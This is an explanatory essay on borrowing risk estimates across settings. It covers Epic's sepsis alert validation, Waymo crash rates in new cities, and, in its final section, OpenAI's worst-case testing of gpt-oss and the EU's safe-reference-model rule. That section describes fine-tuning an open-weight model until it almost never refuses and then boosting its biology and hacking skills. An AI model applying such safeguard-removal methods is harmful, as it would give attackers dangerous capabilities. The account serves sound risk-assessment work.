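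### Where the accuracy went

A different sepsis rate cannot by itself explain the fall in AUC, because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, regardless of how rare sepsis is. Differences between the hospitals' patients can explain some of the fall. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

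*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the AUC of a later version of the model depended on which patients were counted. Across 198,494 encounters at a group of Massachusetts hospitals, the AUC was 0.89. But about two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A septic patient is easier to tell apart from someone with a sprained ankle than from someone else who is seriously ill. The 0.89 is therefore a poor planning estimate for a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

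The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, while the Michigan team used a composite definition that included clinical criteria. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of predictions against three standard definitions, which classed 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of encounters as sepsis and gave AUCs of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. They also cite a study of the original model that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

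The disagreement about timing turned out to be important. Epic had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to test how much the result depends on which scores one counts:

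| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row is better than Epic's figures, but it includes scores from after the patient had sepsis. The bottom row is what matters to a doctor who wants a warning. Since 4.9% of the patients had sepsis, a 5% success rate is about what the staff would get by picking patients at random.

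Part of that last drop comes from using treatment as an input. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. The model then appeared to predict what the doctor already suspected. Early predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. When they counted only predictions made before the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Very roughly, 0.09 of the drop in Epic's model came from predicting earlier and another 0.06 from using doctors' orders as inputs.

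Timing was also a problem in two county emergency departments, where the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

### Epic's reply, and what tuning can repair

Epic said the Michigan researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should precede real use. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, quotes the company's statement, which described a threshold of 6 as low and suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients who might have sepsis. The company said ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

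This is a weak defence. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of septic patients at 6 and would have missed more.

Epic made a better argument about the 183 septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. It said the alerts would probably have caught patients whom the staff might otherwise have missed. Wong and colleagues took the same number as a sign of how little the model added, since it was only 7% of the septic patients. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts. If each alert took five minutes to check, finding one of these patients would take about three hours, which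 is worthwhile if it saves a life. But nobody knows whether the staff would have acted on those alerts, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them.

Tuning can mean recalibration or retraining. Recalibration uses local outcomes to correct the risk assigned to each score. If 10% of patients with a score of 20 developed sepsis at the source hospitals but only 4% do so locally, the hospital treats a score of 20 as a 4% risk and adjusts its alert threshold accordingly. This doesn't change how patients are ranked, so the AUC stays the same. Retraining uses local records to recalculate the weight of each input, which can change the ranking.

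| Cause of the gap | Does recalibration repair it? | Does retraining repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis is more or less common | Yes | Yes |
| Patients are harder to tell apart | No | Partly |
| The definition of sepsis differs | Only the risk attached to each score | Yes, if the hospital labels its past cases by its own definition |
| Training or testing includes scores from too late in the stay | No | Only if someone changes which scores count |
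| Treatment leaks into the inputs | No | Only if someone removes those inputs |

If a hospital retrains the model on its own records but keeps antibiotics as an input, it may make the leak worse, because its doctors' antibiotic orders will predict their diagnoses very well.

### The revised model

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. The Massachusetts group that Dutta and colleagues studied trained its model on about 250,000 encounters. A hospital that does this still uses Epic's design and list of inputs, but fits the weights to its own patients'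 data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the locally trained version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients:

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
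| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so this time the borrowed accuracy figure was about right or even pessimistic. The original model did worse at all four systems, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. (Epic's first claim was evidently true of some hospitals.)

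The threshold still did not transfer. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

Correcting for the sepsis rate would not have been enough either. If MetroHealth had put its own sepsis rate into the formula with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, it would have expected about 7% of its alerts to be correct. The actual share was 20%, because the specificity had changed along with the sepsis rate.

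The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the patients who are hardest to detect. The new model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. They made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The leak seems to be much smaller than before. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell by between 0.01 and 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But when they used the first order for a lactate test, another early sign of suspicion, as the cutoff, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

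Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that alerts reduce deaths, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. They consider that study highly prone to bias, partly because it identified septic patients from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

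### How many local patients a check needs

A hospital has to check how the model performs on its own patients, because more data from other hospitals would not settle that. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined results for the original model from 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. But it attributed 99.7% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance.

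The number of septic patients limits what such a check can show, since there are always plenty of others. The margin of error on the sensitivity is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of septic patients:

| Septic patients | Margin on the sensitivity | Admissions needed if 7% have sepsis | Admissions needed if 2% have sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,400 | 5,000 |
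| 400 | ±5 points | 5,700 | 20,000 |

A hundred septic patients are enough for a useful first check. An AUC of 0.63 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.68, which rules out Epic's 0.76. Michigan admitted a hundred septic patients about every two weeks. Four hundred are better for choosing a threshold. Recalibrating the whole range of scores requires even more, because the hospital needs enough septic patients at each level of risk.

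The workload is quicker to measure, because counting alerts requires no diagnoses. After 1,000 admissions, a hospital can estimate an alert rate of 18% to within about 2.4 percentage points. It can do all this before clinicians see any alerts. Dutta and colleagues ran the model for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not influence treatment or the diagnoses that the researchers later used to evaluate the alerts.

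An editorial published with the 2021 paper called on health systems to support data scientists who can make such checks. The four-system study recommends that any hospital adopting the new model validate it locally. One check may not be enough, because patients and medical practice change while a fixed model stays the same. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes proposals to monitor medical AI products routinely after release, as regulators do with drugs.

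A hospital's size limits how often it can usefully repeat the check. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline, but their hospitals had over 240 septic patients a week. A small hospital with two a week would need about a year to reach 100, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Until it has enough cases, the hospital can pool its records with those of similar hospitals nearby, or combine its few cases with the vendor's figures, though it would then have the same difficulty choosing weights as the insurance office.

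## Crash rates of driverless taxis in new cities

Crashes that hurt people are rare, so a city about to get driverless taxis has to wait longer for useful local data than a large hospital, which can check a sepsis alert on its own patients within weeks. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities, and it announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driverless operations in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. An insurer in Denver needs a crash rate before the first trip, so it has to decide whether the rate from Phoenix or San Francisco is a good enough substitute.

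### The record in five cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. On its safety data hub, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. These are the rates for crashes with any injury:

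| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 (0.42–0.74) | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 (0.50–0.87) | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 (0.66–1.12) | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 (0.26–0.93) | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 (0.33–1.67) | 6.44 | 87% |
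| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

(The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to the crash counts that its rates imply.)

Human crash rates differ more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's rates differ by no more than chance could produce. Here, an insurer borrowing data from another city would get better predictions from Waymo's raw crash rate than from its ratio to the human rate, although Wang and colleagues suggested borrowing comparisons rather than raw outcomes. Waymo's raw rate in Phoenix predicts about 46 injury crashes over its 82.4 million miles in San Francisco, where it had about 55. Its Phoenix rate was 29% of the human rate, and applying that ratio to San Francisco's human rate predicts 160. San Francisco's ratio predicts 18 crashes in Phoenix, where Waymo had about 52.

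One possible reason is that Waymo's percentage reduction in crashes depends on which types of crash are common locally. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15, so they avoided nearly all of these. They avoided only about half of rear-end injury crashes, having 88 where human drivers would have had 169. If a city's human crashes were half intersection and half rear-end, the reduction would be 72%. If they were 90% intersection and 10% rear-end, it would be 91%. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, breaks down crashes the same way over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that intersection crashes showed the largest reduction in that study too.

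Atlanta, the area with the fewest miles, offers a small test. The other four areas have a combined rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the cars in Atlanta would have had about 6 injury crashes over their 8.6 million miles, and they had 7. So 0.67 is a reasonable central estimate for a sixth city, as long as the cars there drive in similar conditions.

### Reweighting for a different mix of roads

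Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. A service that uses freeways heavily will have a different crash rate even if the cars are equally good. If the planner knows the rate on each type of road, the correction is the same as the insurance office's correction for simple and complex claims:

target rate = sum over road types of (source rate on that type × that type's share of driving in the target city)

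Suppose the cars have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 on freeways. In a city where they drive 80% of their miles downtown and 20% on freeways, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 crashes per million miles. In a city where they drive 30% downtown and 70% on freeways, the rate is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. A planner who used the first city's rate for the second would expect nearly twice as many crashes as the second city would have.

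The shares have to describe the taxis' driving, which differs from residents' driving. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters by applying the formula to human drivers. They started from the county-wide human crash rates in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and weighted these rates by the miles Waymo's cars had driven there. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does.

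In San Francisco, this correction raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 per million miles to 8.08 (90% interval 7.77 to 8.40). It raised the rate by 14% in the county that contains Phoenix and by 21% in Los Angeles. The effect also depends on the severity of the crash. In Los Angeles, the correction raised the rate of injury crashes by 34% but made no clear difference to the rate of serious ones.

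Waymo's cars also drive more at night than human drivers do. They did 40.5% of their San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and human crash rates in those hours were 25% above average. Adjusting for the time of day alone raised the human rate by 7%. Chen and colleagues did not have the data to adjust for place and time together, but Waymo researchers have since done so for 127 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than humans would have had at the same places and times. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that 189 of the 359 would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. A new service that ran only in the daytime would therefore avoid fewer crashes per mile than one that also ran at night.

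The mix also changes as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few human crashes. The correction was below 1 at first and rose as the cars moved into the busier northeast. A planner in Denver could overestimate crashes in the first months by using the mature mix, or underestimate later crashes by extrapolating from those months.

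Even with the right shares, the formula assumes that a mile on one type of road is equally risky in both cities. This is false for human drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) reports 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates on surface streets have been much steadier, but that does not show that its freeway rates will be.

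### Doubts about the human comparison

Waymo's employees did most of this research, and two of their adjustments raise the crash rate for human drivers, which makes the driverless cars look safer. One corrects for where the cars drive. The other adds injury crashes that go unreported to the police. The federal road safety agency estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, so dividing the human rate by 0.68 to include them raises it by 47%.

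Both adjustments correct for something real, but the results depend on them. Without either, and using the location corrections from 2024, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 90% to about 80% in San Francisco and from 65% to about 32% in Los Angeles. The 32% figure for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary by location. Airbag crashes are a useful check because Waymo makes no allowance for unreported ones, and its cars still had 77% fewer in Los Angeles.

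The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, did its own study of four cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. This broadly supports Waymo's claim, though the reduction is smaller and applies to a broader class of crash. IIHS also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement, which matters because Waymo and its critics both rely on the crash reports that companies file there.

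Crash comparisons based on insurance claims don't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

A planner who builds a human benchmark from published statistics can easily use the wrong unit. In 2022 the police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in the United States, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so the planner should compare it with 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of 1.8.

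None of these figures applies to another company's cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared Waymo with Cruise in San Francisco. Waymo had about 14 crashes of any kind per million miles, and Cruise had 59 to 64, depending on the permit it was driving under. Some of that gap may come from driving on different streets and at different hours. Still, the fourfold difference between the two companies in one city is larger than any difference between Waymo's injury rates in the five cities.

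### A forecast for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, takes up the insurer's problem directly, using 648 Waymo crashes of every severity between June 2025 and April 2026. Actuaries usually estimate a city's rate as a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average of all cities

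The weight Z given to a city's own crash rate rises with the number of miles driven there. Austin's own rate was 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its Z was only 0.12 because few miles had been driven there, so its estimate is 6.1, close to the overall average of 5.59. A city with no miles has a Z of zero, so its estimate is the overall average.

Jang tries to improve on this by giving more weight to data from similar cities. Based on road networks, pedestrians and past crashes, the model rates Boston and Miami as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix. With only four source cities, this method did not predict crash rates in a city left out of the data any better than treating all cities alike. In simulations, the learned measure of similarity needed about twelve cities to reliably outperform a simpler one.

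Every method that let rates differ between cities did far better than a single rate for all of them. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles and Austin 10.15, a much wider spread than in the injury rates. Part of that spread probably comes from how Jang had to estimate each city's mileage, which was by dividing the total according to the city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025. Waymo's later totals imply that in the first half of 2026 Phoenix's share was about 26%, rather than the 40% Jang used, and Austin's was 11% rather than 6%. If those later shares had held for the whole period, the four cities' rates would range only from about 4.5 to 7.0 crashes per million miles.

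The forecasts for the new cities look too low. Their medians are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, but no observed city had fewer than 2.9. The model multiplies the crash rate by about 6 for the software version that most of the cars ran, and the forecasts appear to leave that factor out. Including it gives medians of 4.2, 6.0 and 7.2, which are much closer to the observed rates. An insurer that used the 0.98 forecast to set premiums in Denver could collect about a sixth of what it needs.

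### Snow, school buses and a power cut

The Denver forecast has the narrowest range of the three, from 0.2 to 3.9. But the only weather inputs in Jang's model are rain and fog, and Denver also gets snow. Waymo says none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor its human benchmark covers snow, and reweighting cannot produce a crash rate for it.

The planner can still calculate how dangerous snow would have to be to change the plan. Suppose 5% of the miles in Denver are driven on snow and the other 95% have the usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The overall rate would double only if the snowy miles had about 14 crashes per million, 21 times the usual rate. Waymo could also suspend the service when it snows, as it did in 2024 for heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand. The planner would then need to estimate how many days the city will be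 without driverless taxis.

Some problems do not appear in crash rates. In late 2025 the Austin school district complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, although every US state requires drivers to stop for them. Passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash, and Austin's injury rate is the lowest of the five. A planner who wants to know whether the cars obey traffic law has to count violations separately.

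Average rates also don't show whether failures happen at the same time. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road at around the same time. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless taxis and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they get stuck independently, the city has to clear about one car a day. If they get stuck only during power cuts, and all together, the city has to clear all 1,000 on about one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. The average is the same, but a fire chief who needs clear streets during a power cut has to plan for the second case.

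### Why deaths stay unmeasured

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's record is too short to measure them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three applied to the US rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same arithmetic gives much smaller distances for other outcomes:

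| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if none occurs (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 |

(The first three rates are Waymo's human benchmarks for its five areas. The last is national and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles.)

Waymo's cars do have injury crashes, so they need more than 0.8 million miles to show that they have fewer than human drivers, but about 2 million would usually be enough. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes takes more miles. When Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it reported that human drivers would have had about 1.2 of these crashes and its cars had none. At 8.6 million miles, the expected number was 1.9 and the cars still had none, which the hub shows as a 100% reduction. But cars exactly as dangerous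 as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious-injury crashes over that distance.

Waymo's cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, only just reaching RAND's figure for deaths. That distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths alone, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The record is very good if none of the three was fatal, but if all three were, the rate would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, close to the national death rate.

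The national rate is also a poor standard for any particular city. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that human drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Awan reports that the national average for surface streets is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Driverless taxis would therefore have to drive over 800 million miles on Boston's surface streets without a death to show that they match human drivers there, compared with about 90 million in Memphis.

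The injury rate may not be a reliable guide to the death rate, because fatal crashes differ in kind from less severe ones. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a head-on collision or a pedestrian, and warned that results for minor crashes may not predict results for severe ones. Waymo has simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation of one suburb, where Chen and colleagues found a lower baseline risk than in the rest of Waymo's Phoenix service area.

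The 271 million miles also cover different cities and software versions, and a planner in a new city will have data from only a small fraction of that distance. Even with no deaths, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles would rule out only rates above 35 deaths per 100 million miles, about 32 times the national average.

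## Judging a new AI model by comparison with another

A company about to release a new AI model has no record of its use anywhere. It still has to estimate how much the model could help someone do serious harm, because the choice of safeguards and the decision to release the model both depend on that estimate. The company can test an upper bound directly by making the model as dangerous as it can in the laboratory and measuring the result. Or it can rely on the assessment of an older model that seems at least as dangerous. OpenAI used the first method for its gpt-oss models in 2025, and the European Union has written rules for using the second.

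### OpenAI's worst-case test

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, meaning anyone can download and modify their trained parameters. OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training.

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This method can be badly misleading. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a modified copy outperformed human experts.

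Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in breaking into computer systems.

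OpenAI tested whether these copies reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used written tests rather than a trial with novices, and compared the results with those of human experts, other open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

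| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | About the same |
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | 1 point above | About the same as the best |
| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above |
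| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

(Most of these comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, who used a near-final version of the model. The hacking gap and some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version. There o3 leads on the multiple-choice test as well.)

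The test on unpublished protocols is probably the most informative about biology. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory, inserted realistic mistakes and described what went wrong, so a model could not find the answers online. An expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12 scored 36.4%, and no model reached that score.

In the hacking test, a puzzle counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a puzzle on 5% of its attempts therefore has a 46% chance of getting credit. Each simulated network required a whole chain of steps, and no model completed any of the networks without hints. A human professional could probably have completed them all.

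SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified copies were below High in both fields, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to this decision, though they did not aim to make the final risk judgement. In a later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they no longer mention the decision and instead conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

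### How far the bound can be trusted

OpenAI infers that an attacker is unlikely to bring gpt-oss up to High capability. OpenAI's own modified copies were about as capable as o3 or less so, and o3 was below High. OpenAI also considers an attacker unlikely to make gpt-oss much more capable than it did.

#### Was the training strong enough?

A laboratory's best attempt is a lower bound on what a model can do, because somebody else may find a better method. The model card describes the hacking puzzle results this way, noting that they "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". To use these results as an upper bound, OpenAI has to show that further effort would add little.

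Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer the multiple-choice biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its score. In hacking, none of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. They also checked whether an attacker could gain by restoring biology material that OpenAI had left out of the original training. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. This suggests that restoring the material would not bring a quick gain, although the researchers still list it among the ways they may have underestimated the model. They also note that their specialist training sets were small and the software around the model was simple.

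Outside groups, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the method before the release. METR published its account in October 2025. OpenAI had asked only for recommendations on catastrophic risk that would improve the training or the tests and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table adds up to eight.

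The changes strengthened the bound. OpenAI added training material closer to ProtocolQA, a test on which the model was weak. It also corrected an earlier version of the test, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. By METR's count, OpenAI followed five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities but only two of six on additional tests.

METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. Its assignment also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or accidental help from legitimate users. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the result, which an attacker could then modify further without paying for the earlier retraining. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says that this did not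 alter its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

#### Was o3 really below High?

METR's main disagreement with OpenAI concerns the "High" threshold itself. According to METR, o3 was close to the threshold, having beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The claim that o3 and any model no more capable than it were below High therefore depended a good deal on the fourth test, ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions.

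Whether a model beat the experts depended partly on which expert score OpenAI used as the baseline. On the multiple-choice biology test, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the experts' consensus score, which counts their most common answer to each question. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI describes the same 54% as the experts' consensus score in its model card and as the 80th-percentile score in its research paper.

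METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR therefore counts this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. It suggests a company could at least show its current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests.

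Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far below High o3 was. If the gap was narrow, even a small error in the comparison could change the conclusion. One reason to suspect it was narrow is that OpenAI had started treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

OpenAI could have blocked more requests to o3 or withdrawn it if the model had proved more dangerous than expected, but it can do neither with downloaded copies of gpt-oss. A model with downloadable weights therefore needs a larger safety margin than a company-hosted model with the same rating.

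#### What happens when the tools improve?

The parameters of a downloaded model stay the same, but people keep improving the software around it. Many of the modified model's failures at hacking came from problems that had little to do with hacking itself, as it misjudged time limits, had trouble operating its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better control software might correct some of these problems without any change to the model. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which such software improved results, for instance by passing subtasks to other agents. In biology, much of the gain came from the web browser, so better search tools could raise that bound as well.

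Cheaper computing has a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle, instead of 12, to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That many attempts would expose an attacker on a live network, but not one searching a private copy of some software for flaws. If the cost of an attempt fell to a thirtieth of its 2025 level, 367 attempts would cost about as much as 12 did then.

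A planner who is 85% confident in each of the three steps, and thinks errors in them are unrelated, should be only about 61% confident that all three hold. The study is good evidence of how dangerous gpt-oss was at release. Anyone who wants to use its results as a bounding value years later should first repeat the tests with the tools attackers have by then.

### The EU's rule on "similarly safe" models

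Such a study is a lot of work to repeat for a model that hardly differs from one the company has already assessed. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers a shortcut. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

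The relevant rules are in the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Before selling such a model in the EU, a signatory has to identify and analyse the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not. The four risks it must always consider are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The shortcut applies to each risk separately, so a company could borrow an assessment for manipulation and still do a full one for cyberattacks.

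#### Which model can serve as the reference

The company needs a "safe reference model" for the comparison. This can be a model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Any later model must have been through the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and its report must have reached the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules. In either case, the company must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

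The provision for older models is generous. OpenAI's o3 was already on the market in July 2025, so it could meet that condition even if it never underwent the Code's full assessment.

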